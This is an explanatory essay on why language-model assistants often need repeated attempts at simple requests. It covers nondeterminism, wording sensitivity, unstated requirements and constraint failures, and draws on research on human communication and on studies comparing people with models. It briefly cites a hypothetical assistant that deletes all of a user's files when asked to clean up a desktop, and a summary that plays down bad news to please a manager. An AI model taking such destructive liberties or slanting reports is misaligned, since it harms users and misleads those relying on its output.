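# Why AI systems need repeated attempts to follow simple instructions that people understand at once

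## What goes wrong between a simple request and the reply

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large collection of writing. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people give them work in ordinary language, much as they would write to a colleague. Often the first reply is not what the person wanted, and she gets something she can use after two or three rounds of rewording the request, adding a sentence or simply running it again. Several different failures give the impression that the model did not understand an instruction that any colleague would have understood at once. The comparison is also untested, because no colleague was given the same instruction.

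For example, an analyst uploads a twenty-page progress report on a software project and types "Summarise this report for my manager." She does not say how long the summary should be, whether her manager must decide on the project's budget next week or only wants to keep up, or whether he has already read the chapter on costs. She also does not mention that page 14 discusses a colleague's sick leave, which should not be passed on.

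Researchers knew about these gaps long before chat models existed. In *Automatic summarising*, Sparck Jones (1998) listed what the writer of a summary has to know. Purpose mattered most to her, which covered the situation in which somebody will use the summary, its audience, and its use. For example, a summary that replaces the original differs from one that refreshes the memory of somebody who has read it. Purpose then guides the choice of material, format and style. In one of her examples, the writer summarising a company's progress report must decide whether to keep its division into tasks or regroup them as finished and unfinished, whether one sentence is enough, and whether to spell out the department's acronyms. The source text alone cannot settle these questions, and she considered the general-purpose summary an illusion. She also thought that full knowledge of source and purpose would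 still leave room for judgement, so two quite different summaries can both be good.

### How a chat model gets from prompt to reply

Developers build a chat model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of documents. A model fresh from this stage continues whatever text it receives. After the analyst's sentence, it might produce "and send it to him by Friday", because office emails often continue that way.

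Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on example conversations, on people's ratings of its replies and on tasks that a program can check. OpenAI has tuned its models on text in the form of conversations in which the model plays only the assistant, according to its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the models should behave. Developers increasingly look to post-training for improvements, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on that year's international review of AI risks. Some of the failures described below may also begin in training.

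When the analyst presses Enter, the model receives a prompt, which is all the text that precedes its reply. Six words of the prompt are her instruction. The prompt also includes the uploaded report and any earlier messages in the chat. It may include messages from the company that runs the model or from the developer of the app, and OpenAI notes that users may not know these exist.

The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one partly at random, a step called sampling. The software adds this token to the text and the process repeats, so an early choice affects everything after it. A summary that opens with "The project is three weeks late" will continue differently from one that opens with "The project has four parts". Some models generate hidden reasoning before the reply, also token by token.

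A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Even at zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, the same prompt often brings different replies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering essay from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round numbers, and a rounded sum depends on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions. The analyst's summary may therefore differ because other people were using the service at the same time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how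 a tiny rounding difference in the first few tokens can grow into a different chain of reasoning.

The model has plenty of general information about managers, for instance that they tend to want conclusions first, but it knows only what the prompt contains about the analyst's manager, unless the service also keeps a memory of the user. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved notes, the user's standing instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail as sources such a memory can draw on. OpenAI warns there that memory does not keep every detail of every conversation.

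### Four failures that look alike

A reply can fail because of chance or because of wording that makes no difference to what the analyst meant. Suppose the summary goes through the report chapter by chapter and mentions the delay in its last line. The analyst opens a new chat, sends the same words, and this time the delay comes first. Her request was good enough, and the first attempt failed by chance. Or suppose she writes "Could you sum up the attached report? It's for my manager" and gets five bullet points, where her original wording produced a full page. That would be wording sensitivity, a change in the answer when the wording or format changes but the meaning doesn't. She can't tell from one reply to each version whether chance or wording caused the difference. She would have to send each version several times and see whether replies to different versions differ more than replies to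 the same version.

Another kind of reply misses an unstated requirement, a condition that a competent reader could work out from the request or the situation. The summary might advise the analyst to "raise the delay with your manager", which makes it unsuitable to forward to him. Or it might report the sick leave on page 14 even though that page is headed "Confidential, HR only". *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, uses the term "background desiderata" for the wider class of implicit standards that a user might not mention even if asked about her goals. For example, a programmer who wants help with some code probably does not want it back in another programming language.

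Anthropic wants models to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", and a model can err either way. A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several to choose from, and someone who asks for better flow in an essay does not want new content. A model that plays down the delay in a summary because managers like good news has read far too much into the request.

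A request may also be missing information that nobody could work out from it, such as a fact or a preference. Nobody could tell from the twenty pages that the manager has read the chapter on costs, or that he reads on his phone and wants half a page. Fortune (2025), reporting advice from Anthropic's staff, gives the example "Draft an email to my boss". The improved version adds details that a stranger could not have supplied: the boss's name, the subject, which documents are due and when, and that the two are on friendly terms.

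OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announces a new memory system, shows how knowing facts about a user can change ChatGPT's reply. A user asks what to buy in order to use automatic flash metering with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT returns a general shopping list and leaves the user to check which parts fit together. With memory, it names the user's camera, underwater housing and flashes and recommends a particular trigger. The wording of the question is the same both times, though OpenAI chose the example, so it doesn't show how often memory helps. The announcement also includes a case in which memory makes the reply worse. A user wants takeaway food for the evening, and ChatGPT relies on an old note and suggests places in Singapore, which the user has since left.

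Underspecification, the usual word for what a prompt leaves out, covers both unstated requirements and missing information. *What Prompts Don't Say (2025)* examines the conditions that prompts omit, and *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation (2025)* cites work in linguistics that treats underspecification as a common feature of human language. Unstated requirements can be hard to distinguish from missing information. If page 14 has no heading and the analyst's company merely has a custom that such matters stay with HR, the requirement becomes missing information for a model, though a colleague would still apply it.

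An example in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, the company's guide for users, raises a similar doubt. When asked "can you suggest some changes", Claude will sometimes list suggestions when the user wanted it to make the changes. One could call this an excessively literal reading or a fair answer to the question, and plenty of colleagues would have sent a list too.

In the remaining kind of failure, the prompt contains everything necessary. The analyst adds "no more than 200 words, and no names of staff". These are constraints, which are requirements stated in the prompt that somebody can check. The summary has 260 words and one name, but if she asks what the limit was, the model gives it correctly. OpenAI makes the same distinction in its account of what can go wrong. An assistant may misunderstand the task, as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files, or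 it may understand the task and make a mistake in carrying it out, as when it gives a wrong dose for a medicine.

Users can mistake one kind of failure for another. When a conversation in ChatGPT grows too long, the system cuts it down, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not notice. If the message containing the 200-word limit has been cut, the system may seem careless when it no longer has the instruction. Hidden instructions can have a similar effect. OpenAI ranks a developer's instructions above a user's, so an analyst who asks for three pages in an app whose developer has ordered short replies will get a short reply and may never find out why.

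### What each kind of retry can repair

Running the same prompt again changes nothing except chance, so it can repair only failures in which chance played a part. How many runs it takes follows from a short calculation. Let each try succeed with probability *p*, independently of the others, and let *m* be the mean number of tries up to and including the first success. The analyst always makes one try. With probability 1 − *p* it fails and she is back where she started. So *m* = 1 + (1 − *p*)*m*, which gives *m* = 1/*p*. At *p* = 0.7 that is 1.4 tries and at *p* = 0.3 it is 3.3. The mean hides some long runs of bad luck:

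| Chance of success per try | Mean number of tries | Chance that three tries all fail | Tries for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.1% | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.7% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 12.5% | 5 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 34.3% | 9 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 72.9% | 29 |

A model that gets a type of request right seven times in ten will still fail some users three times in a row, and those users will hardly believe that the next attempt might work.

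The formula applies to one request with one fixed *p*, and using an average success rate over many requests can mislead. If half of a user's requests succeed with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1, the average success rate is 0.5, which suggests two tries per request. The true mean is about 5.6, because each request in the hard half takes ten tries on average. If the hard half never succeeds, the mean is infinite. The formula also assumes that tries are independent. Typing "try again" in the same chat breaks that assumption, because the failed summary is now part of the prompt and affects the next one. To get an independent try, the analyst has to regenerate the reply or open a new chat. She also has to have read the report to recognise a good summary.

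Rewording a request can fix a failure caused by its wording, but people also credit rewording for successes that happened by chance. If *p* is 0.5 and the analyst's second version succeeds, she will believe the new wording made the difference, even though the old wording would have worked half the time. People can form baseless prompting habits this way.

When a request leaves out a requirement, the dependable fix is to state it. "Write it so that I can forward it, and leave out anything marked confidential" makes two unstated conditions explicit, though the model may still fail to follow them. Rerunning the request sometimes helps too, if the model applies the unstated condition on some runs but not others.

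Rerunning a prompt is close to useless when it lacks information the model needs. One of ten summaries may happen to leave out the chapter on costs, but the model can't tell that this is the right one. The analyst can, because she knows what the manager has read, and she could have typed that fact in far less time. Either she adds it to the prompt or the model asks her a clarifying question before starting work. Both companies want their models to ask in some cases. Anthropic reserves clarification for "genuine ambiguity", and OpenAI wants its models to consider which actions depend on an assumption about what the user intends. Guessing wrong about which files to delete may do far more harm than guessing wrong about the length of a summary, which takes a minute to fix.

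A broken constraint is the easiest failure to fix by retrying, because someone can check whether the reply meets the constraint. A program can count the words in a summary and request another until one has 200 or fewer. Anthropic similarly recommends that developers who need output in an exact data format ask for that format plainly and build in retries. For a person, it is usually quicker to point out the mistake and ask for a correction.

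None of this shows that a colleague would have done better. Anthropic advises users to think of Claude as a brilliant new employee who doesn't know how the firm does things, and to test a prompt by showing it to a colleague who knows little about the task; if the colleague would be confused, Claude will be too. But a disappointed user is usually thinking of someone she has worked with for several years. That colleague can walk over and ask her questions, shares common ground with her (knowledge they both have and know they both have), and has tacit knowledge of the office that neither of them could fully write down.

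The claim that a human would understand at once therefore needs testing, and the result will depend on which human is tested. A fair comparison would give a stranger and the model the same twenty pages and the same six-word request, allow each the same number of questions, and have the manager judge both summaries.

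## How people understand instructions, and how often they fail

A colleague who writes the right summary after hearing a six-word instruction has relied on much more than those words. Philosophers, psychologists and sociologists have tried to explain where this additional understanding comes from. They disagree about how much of it the speaker could have put into words, and therefore about how well a listener who has only the words can be expected to do.

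### Working out what the speaker must have meant

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975), the usual starting point in philosophy, treats talk as a joint effort in which people expect each other to contribute whatever the conversation needs at that stage. Grice called this the Cooperative Principle and broke it down into maxims. A speaker should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, say only what she believes and has evidence for, be relevant, and be clear, brief and orderly. The same expectations apply outside conversation. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six.

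Speakers can convey things they never say because listeners assume they are cooperating. A driver whose car is stranded says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said the garage is open, but his answer would be irrelevant if he thought it was shut, so the driver takes him to mean that it is open, or at least may be. Grice called this kind of unstated meaning an implicature. A listener may grasp an implicature instantly, but Grice insisted that she must also be able to work it out by argument: the speaker has said one thing, he could be cooperating only if he also believed another, he knows she can see this, and he has done nothing to stop her thinking it.

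The analyst's request works the same way. She would have no reason to say "for my manager" if it made no difference who read the summary. So she must want something that suits him, and a summary that tells her to "raise the delay with your manager" misses the implicature because it addresses her instead. But this kind of reasoning doesn't show that the summary should be half a page long or that it should leave out the chapter on costs.

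According to Grice, a listener working out an implicature needs the ordinary meaning of the words and what they refer to, the maxims, the context, and other background knowledge. Both parties must have all of this available, and both must know or assume that they do. Wide reading could supply the meanings and plenty of background knowledge, but not the context of a particular request or any assurance to the speaker about what her listener knows. Grice accepted that even when all these conditions are met, the implicature may remain vague, because several different beliefs might each make a remark cooperative. Two competent colleagues could therefore interpret the same request differently without either making a mistake.

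### Checking as the conversation goes

Grice describes a listener who reasons about a finished remark. The recorded conversations that Clark and Brennan (1991) examined in *Grounding in Communication* were messier. In one, a man they call Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, but stumbles over the last word. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says no. On Clark and Brennan's view, Alan had uttered a question at the start, but he hadn't managed to ask it until Barbara understood him and he had some sign that she did.

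In a process called grounding, two people add what one of them has said to their common ground. They stop when both believe the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. How much evidence they want depends on what is at stake. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, gives the example of two people meeting at a restaurant. If Don will be sitting at the bar anyway and it hardly matters when Michael turns up, Don needs less evidence that Michael has understood the arrangement. People look for positive signs of understanding, such as a nod, an "uh huh", steady attention or an answer that fits the question, and don't treat silence as proof.

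Clark and Brennan argue that people in conversation try to limit the total effort both of them spend between the first words and the moment they agree that the listener has understood. Grice's maxims can be read as advice to produce a short, complete sentence that the listener will understand without help, but Clark and Brennan object that speakers often lack the time to compose one, make errors on the way, or don't know enough about the listener to get it right. It often takes less work overall to say something rough and let the other person help finish it. A six-word request to someone at the next desk is therefore sensible, because she can ask "The whole thing?" with almost no effort.

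The medium affects how much effort people need to understand each other. Clark and Brennan compared seven media on eight properties. Face-to-face conversation has six of them: people share surroundings, see each other, hear each other, receive words as they are spoken, can send signals at the same time, and take turns in order. Email has only the other two, since either person can reread a message and the writer can revise it before sending. They reasoned that a writer should put more work into a message when the reader can't easily help repair a misunderstanding. A chat with a model is somewhere in between. The turns stay in order and the reply takes seconds, but the model can't see a puzzled look, and the user gets no feedback while writing. She learns how the model interpreted her message only from the finished reply.

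### What stays out of the words

Another view is that some of what guides a listener can't be put into a request, however long. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. For example, a person can pick out an acquaintance's face in a crowd of a thousand but usually can't say how. Polanyi noted that the police could draw out some of this knowledge by letting witnesses choose from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. But a witness still has to match the pictures to the face she remembers, and she can't explain how she does that.

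In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why nobody has written it down. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that somebody could write down but hasn't, perhaps because it is secret or because they don't realise that the other person lacks it. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, such as how to keep a bicycle upright. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society. Riding a bicycle through traffic, for example, takes a sense of what drivers and pedestrians in that town expect of one another, which a rider picks up by living among them. In an earlier study of laboratories that tried to copy a new type of laser, Collins found none that succeeded from written sources alone. The ones that got a laser working had been in contact with people who already had one.

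Most of what the analyst's manager leaves out looks relational. She could type that he reads on his phone, but it doesn't occur to her. The custom that news of a colleague's illness stays with HR is harder to classify. She can write it down in a sentence, but a reader would still have to judge whether "the team was short-handed in March" gives too much away.

Ludwig Wittgenstein gave an example in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that shows why such a sentence leaves questions open. He imagines a speaker who asks someone to show the children a game. The person teaches them to gamble with dice, and the speaker protests that he didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of dice, and excluded them, when he gave the order. He need not have, and his objection is still fair.

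Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to write number series. Told to keep adding 2, the pupil writes 996, 998, 1000 and then 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil sincerely believes that he has continued in the same way. All the examples he has seen fit his version of the rule as well as they fit the teacher's. The teacher could add a second rule for applying the first, but the pupil could misapply that one too. In Wittgenstein's view, people continue in the same way because they share the same training and practices, and rules work only when people already have these in common.

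In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), the sociologist Harold Garfinkel describes asking his students to write part of an ordinary conversation on the left of a page and what the speakers had understood each other to be talking about on the right. The right-hand column was longer. When he kept asking for more precision, the students eventually complained that the task was impossible, since every explanation they wrote needed explaining in turn. Garfinkel also had students demand such explanations from friends and family. When one student asked an acquaintance what she meant by saying she had had a flat tyre, the acquaintance was first stunned and then angry. People evidently expect others to fill in a good deal for themselves, which limits how many clarifying questions a listener can politely ask.

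Computer scientists met a related difficulty when they tried to write everything down for a machine. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) set out in formal logic how one person could get into conversation with another by telephone. They had to add a statement that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number, because it does not follow in formal logic that things stay as they are. With *n* actions and *m* facts that might change, one may need *mn* such statements, so 50 actions and 200 facts could take 10,000. This is the original form of the frame problem. Logicians have since found compact ways to state that a fact persists unless some action changes it.

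Philosophers now use the name for a broader problem, that of knowing which facts matter. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Daniel Dennett describes a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, although it knows the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, but it is still proving that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls when the bomb goes off. A third is still listing irrelevant facts to ignore when its bomb goes off. A person would see right away that the bomb was what mattered. Likewise, if the analyst says "make the second paragraph shorter", a colleague leaves the other paragraphs alone and keeps the date of the manager's meeting, without going through a list of what to preserve.

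### How badly people do with words alone

All these accounts were meant to explain why people understand each other so well. Experiments show that people also often misunderstand each other, and that speakers tend not to notice.

In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a Stanford graduate student, asked people to tap the rhythm of a well-known song on a table while a listener tried to name it. *Brain Lessons* (Temple Law School, 2021) reports that listeners identified 3 of 120 songs, or 2.5%. The tappers had predicted 50%. They heard the tune in their heads as they tapped and assumed the listener heard it too. Their overestimate is more relevant to writing instructions than the listeners' low success rate, which is weak evidence about language because tapping removes nearly everything that distinguishes one song from another.

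Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, tested whether speakers misjudge actual sentences in the same way. Each speaker read ambiguous sentences aloud, trying to convey one particular meaning, and then estimated whether the listener had understood it. For "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", a picture showed the speaker which of the two was cycling, according to the essay *Illusion of Transparency*. A University of Chicago news article by Schonwlad, *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, describes the design and results. There were 40 pairs and 16 sentences, 12 with ambiguous grammar and 4 with an ambiguous word, such as "letter". Although the experimenters had warned the speakers about the ambiguity, listeners misunderstood 39% of the time. With two possible meanings, guessing would give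 50%, so the speakers' intonation had helped only a little.

The student newspaper Chicago Maroon reported that speakers believed they had succeeded 72% of the time, when the true figure was 61%. Speakers made larger errors in both directions, which partly cancel out in this 11-point gap. They thought 46% of the sentences that listeners got wrong had come across, and they doubted 12% of those that listeners got right. (Schonwlad presents the 46% as the failure rate among sentences that speakers considered successful, but only the reading given here fits the other numbers: 0.39 × 0.46 + 0.61 × 0.88 = 0.72.) So a speaker who thought she had been clear was wrong about one time in four.

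Another 37 people, who also knew the intended meanings, listened to recordings and guessed that listeners had understood 56% of the time, which was slightly too low. Knowing the answer, which may explain the tappers' overconfidence, therefore doesn't seem to explain the speakers'. Keysar and Henly concluded that the act of speaking itself causes it. If that carries over to typing, an analyst may get a better judgment of her prompt by asking somebody else, even a person who knows exactly what she wants.

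*Ambiguity, Accessibility, and a Division of Labor for Communicative Success* (Ferreira, 2008) reviews evidence that speakers rarely take much trouble to avoid ambiguity and seem to choose whatever wording comes most easily to them. Listeners have to work out what is meant, and they also misjudge how well they have done so. In the Chicago study, they were just as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood. Ren, Grant and Keysar had Italians listen to speech in Spanish and in a Chinese dialect. The Italians overestimated their understanding more with Spanish, because its closeness to Italian made them confident. Mandarin speakers showed the reverse pattern. Familiar-sounding language thus makes listeners more likely to think they have understood when they haven't, which leaves them no reason to ask a question.

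Keysar and Henly deliberately chose ambiguous sentences, so their 39% figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary instructions fail. Prescription labels are a better test because patients use them at home and a mistake can do harm. In *Literacy and Misunderstanding Prescription Drug Labels*, Davis and colleagues (2006) showed five labels to 395 adults at American clinics that served mostly poor patients. Depending on the label, 67% to 91% explained it correctly. Among patients with low literacy, 71% could correctly state the instruction "Take two tablets by mouth twice daily", but only 35% could show how many tablets to take in a day. Their difficulty resembles that of Wittgenstein's pupil, and of the model that can state a word limit and still exceed it.

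### What repair and shared history add

People do far better when the listener can answer back. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated eight pairs of students with a screen between partners. Each student had the same 12 abstract figures, made from the pieces of a Chinese puzzle, and the figures had no standard names. One student, the director, had the figures in a set order, and the other, the matcher, had to put hers in the same order. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time, and could talk as much as they liked.

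In the first round, directors needed an average of 41 words and 3.7 turns per figure. By the sixth, they needed 8 words and about one turn. One director first described a figure as "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended by calling it "the ice skater". The error rate was only 2%.

The same study also counted how often the exchange took its simplest form, in which the director described the figure and the matcher accepted the description straight away. This happened for 18% of the figures in the first round and 84% in the last. Immediate understanding was therefore the exception in the first round, but the pairs still got nearly everything right by adding to descriptions, asking about them and offering better ones. Someone who watched only the sixth round would see two people who usually understood each other at once, and would miss the five rounds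 that made this possible. People who have worked together for several years are like pairs in the sixth round or later.

Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), returning to these figures, describe a problem of coordination in which partners can understand each other efficiently only if their beliefs about their common ground match. For example, "the ice skater" is an excellent description for the partner who shares that common ground but a poor one for a newcomer.

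Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, measured how much of the success comes from repair by removing the chance for it. Directors told builders, who were strangers to them, how to assemble ten Lego models of six to eight blocks each. Twenty-eight pairs could talk freely, and in half of those the director could also see the builder's blocks. Another ten directors could study each model for as long as they wanted before recording their instructions on tape, and ten builders later worked from the tapes.

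In Clark and Krych's experiment, builders who had only a director's taped instructions got 39% of the models wrong, compared with 5% when the partners could talk but the director could not see the blocks. The builders with tapes did worse even though they paused or rewound them 7.7 times on average. The best pair working from tape made as many errors as the worst pair that could talk. One builder got all ten models wrong, and another person given the same tapes got nine wrong, so Clark and Krych blame the directors for much of the failure.

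Letting the director see the blocks mainly saved time. Pairs took 90 seconds per model and used 213 words when he could see them, compared with 194 seconds and 450 words when he couldn't. Builders would hold a block just above where they thought it belonged, and the director would say yes or correct them, sometimes in the middle of his own sentence. Seeing each other's faces made no measurable difference. Seeing the blocks helped because the director could tell what the builder had understood before she built on a mistake.

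Of the conditions in this research, the taped instructions most resemble a first prompt. An ordinary stranger can go over the words as often as he likes but can't ask anything. Although the task was plain and the people on both sides were willing, more than a third of the models they built were wrong. The error rate is probably lower for office requests, which involve familiar things such as summaries, because Clark and Krych designed the models so that nobody could describe them as a bridge or an animal. They also point out that newspaper reporters and novelists get no immediate feedback and seem to be understood. Writers have learned through training and experience how to revise for an absent reader, but most people typing to a chat model have had little such practice.

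### A listener who has read widely but was never there

A language model has been trained on far more text than any colleague has read, but it does not share the user's situation. The accounts above lead to different expectations about how well it will understand instructions.

If Grice is right, the model should do well when the wording and general knowledge are enough to work out what an instruction means, but badly when this also takes context it lacks. An analyst who supplies that context, for example by pasting in the manager's last email, should avoid most of these failures. Provided that the model can carry out the reasoning, Grice's account gives no reason to expect a human stranger with the same text to do better.

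Clark and Brennan would also expect the stranger to struggle, but their remedy is conversation. They would expect first attempts between parties with little common ground to fail fairly often, and the success rate to climb steeply once the listener can ask questions, show a draft or take a correction. On this view, a short exchange is a better use of effort than perfecting the first prompt. A model that guesses instead of asking skips the exchange that makes people reliable, however much text it was trained on.

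Collins was more pessimistic. Speakers can repair relational gaps by writing things down once they notice them, but he thought that collective tacit knowledge came only from taking part in a society, and in 2010 he saw no way for a machine to acquire it. If he was right, machines will still make some mistakes of tact and fit that a stranger from the same town would avoid, and neither a longer prompt nor a clarifying question will prevent them. However, a very large collection of writing records people taking part in societies, including thousands of arguments about who should have kept quiet about what. Nobody in 1966 or 2010 could test how much of a practice a listener can pick up by reading about it.

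Wittgenstein and Garfinkel give reasons to doubt that long lists of conditions work, because each added condition must itself be applied and can go wrong in a new way. Training should work better than rules, because people learn to follow instructions in the same way through examples and corrections. Post-training on people's ratings looks a little like that process, so a model could get better at meeting requirements that no one ever states.

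Of these explanations, only the wider form of the frame problem implies that the model may have the decisive fact, from pretraining or the prompt, and fail to use it. In that case, extra context would not help and might hurt by adding more facts to sort through. A hint should help even if it contains no new information.

Page 14 of the analyst's report can be used to tell these apart. If the summary mentions the sick leave even though the page is headed confidential, missing context can't be the cause. If the sick leave disappears when the analyst adds "check whether anything here should not be passed on", the fault was one of relevance, because the reminder told the model nothing new about page 14. If the page has no such heading and only the firm's custom applies, then on Collins's view the same reminder will work only if the model has somehow absorbed what people in offices keep to themselves.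 A stranger from another office, given the same pages and reminder, would probably omit the sick leave.

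## Experiments that vary the wording, with people and with models

Several research groups have given people and models the same words and compared the results. Their tasks are far simpler than summarising a report for a manager. Most require a yes or no, or a label, so the answer shows whether the reader followed the instruction.

### The same instructions for people and models

In 2022 Webson and Pavlick found that the content of an instruction made little difference to how well three language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3, did a standard task called natural language inference. In this task, the reader gets two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. The models did about equally well when the instruction described the task, when it asked for something else (such as whether the first sentence was positive in tone) and when it was an irrelevant remark about soup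 stock. They did worse only when they had no instruction. Webson and Pavlick concluded that models may not use instructions as people do, but they did not test their assumption that people would do badly with useless instructions.

Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, tested that assumption with workers hired online. They combined 22 prompts with easy sentence pairs to make 194 items, which they gave to both the workers and four models. Each worker saw one test item before a few control items, so nobody could learn the task from earlier items. The researchers excluded 93 workers who finished suspiciously fast.

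They also built every misleading item so that the two possible exercises had opposite answers, so a reader's answer shows which exercise they did. In one item, the reader learns that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit a doe, and must say whether the next sentence, "A Female rabbit is called a buck?", shares many words with that passage. A reader who compares the words answers yes, while one who judges whether the sentence follows from the passage answers no.

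People did what the instruction asked, even when it was odd. When it asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, none of them treated it as an inference exercise. GPT-4 and a smaller model, T0++, treated it as one on all five items with that instruction, and GPT-3.5 and Flan-T5 did so on three of the five. T0++ was not trained on inference exercises, so such training can't explain its answers. Of the models, GPT-4 came closest to people across all ten misleading instructions, although its results varied widely between instructions.

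When given irrelevant text, people behaved much like the models. One item put the remark "Single-family zoning is bad" between a news report about the opera house La Scala and a sentence about where the opera house stands. Workers ignored the remark and judged whether the sentence was true. When the remark was a complaint about Middle English grammar, people got 79% of the inference answers right and the models got between 67% and 83%. Half of the earlier evidence therefore no longer counts against the models, since people also fall back on a plausible task when the words don't give them one. Webson and colleagues allow that inference may be an unusually natural task to fall back on. The other half still applied to most models of 2023, which tended to do a familiar task instead of the stated one, such as writing a summary when the analyst asked for a list of the report's acronyms.

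Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) used an unfamiliar task in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*. In their test, AmbiBench, the reader labels sentences X or Y, and each sentence has two features that could decide the label. For example, "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor place. Because the letters have no meaning of their own and the sentences fit either rule, a model can't find the right rule from the format or the set of possible answers.

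When the prompt contained two labelled examples and an instruction naming the feature, people scored perfectly on five of the six tasks. Two large OpenAI models trained on human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. Large models without that training did relatively poorly, and so did small models with it.

The experimenters also tried an instruction with the feature's name blanked out. People and many of the models then got about half the labels right, as they would by guessing. But when the hidden rule was whether the sentence contained a negation, people got every label right. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that negations stand out more to people than they did to the models. If so, people sometimes understand at once something nobody has told them, because they notice the same things as the person who set the task.

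People lost their lead when they had to find the rule from examples alone. They and the models labelled up to 20 sentences and saw the correct label after each. If the two features vary independently and each occurs half the time, the first example leaves one possible rule for each feature, and every later example has an even chance of ruling one out. The chance that *k* examples still leave both rules possible is 1/2^(*k*−1), which is about 6% after five examples. An ideal learner would make almost no mistakes from then on. People and models fell well short of this, but text-davinci-002 did significantly better than people. Tamkin and colleagues warn against calling the result superhuman, because participants may have grown tired or distracted over 20 sentences.

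To find out where the model's skill came from, they took davinci, a large model without human-feedback training, and trained it further on 272 ambiguous examples from four of the six tasks. It then matched text-davinci-002 on the other two tasks. A control version, trained on the same kinds of sentences with only one feature varying, did not improve at all, so the gain came from practice with ambiguity rather than with the format. So few examples could hardly have taught the model what an animal or a negation is, so it had probably learned those concepts in pretraining.

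Developers now give chat models post-training as a matter of course, so users rarely meet the kind of model that failed AmbiBench.

### Changes that leave the meaning alone

Neither experiment was designed to measure the effect of rewording an instruction. Sclar and colleagues had shown in 2023 that formatting alone, such as capital letters, spaces and separators, could significantly change a model's performance. Most studies of this kind used fairly small models that anyone can download, and a common reply was that larger models would not have the problem.

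In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested that reply on a range of models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They altered questions from well-known test sets, mostly multiple choice, in ways that should not matter. Some alterations added typos or extra spaces, or removed small words. Others put quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, added a persona or an emotional phrase, or replaced the question with a paraphrase written by GPT-4o. A judging model checked samples of every type of alteration, and three experts checked the riskiest ones. In 99.8% of the cases judged, the altered question still contained everything needed to answer it.

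The table gives the drop in accuracy for the most harmful alteration of each kind, in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Damaged words | Marks around the prompt | Added persona or phrase | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

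Larger models handle some alterations better. Stray quotation marks or blank lines cut the smallest Llama's score by a fifth but hardly affected the two commercial models. Damaged words, however, lowered every model's score.

Paraphrase is the closest of the four to what a user does when she tries again in other words, and it lowered accuracy by little more than a point at most for Claude Opus 4.5 and all the downloadable models. GPT-5 lost more, but Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, as many evaluators do to save computing, and they expect it could do better with more. Reasoning may not help much, though. When they had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step before answering questions with damaged words, its accuracy rose, but the loss from the damage shrank only from 2.8 points to 2.4. They also note that a model's paraphrases may be easier for another model to read than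 the original, because they make the language more uniform. A user's hurried rewording might therefore lower accuracy more than these paraphrases did.

Average accuracy can hide a good deal of change, since some questions go from right to wrong while others go the other way. Romanou and colleagues therefore looked at single questions too. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The variance of all the answers then splits exactly into two parts:

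total variance = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The part between questions is large when some questions are always easy for the model and others are always hard. The part within a question is large when the model answers the same question correctly in one version and incorrectly in another. Brittleness is the within-question part divided by the total.

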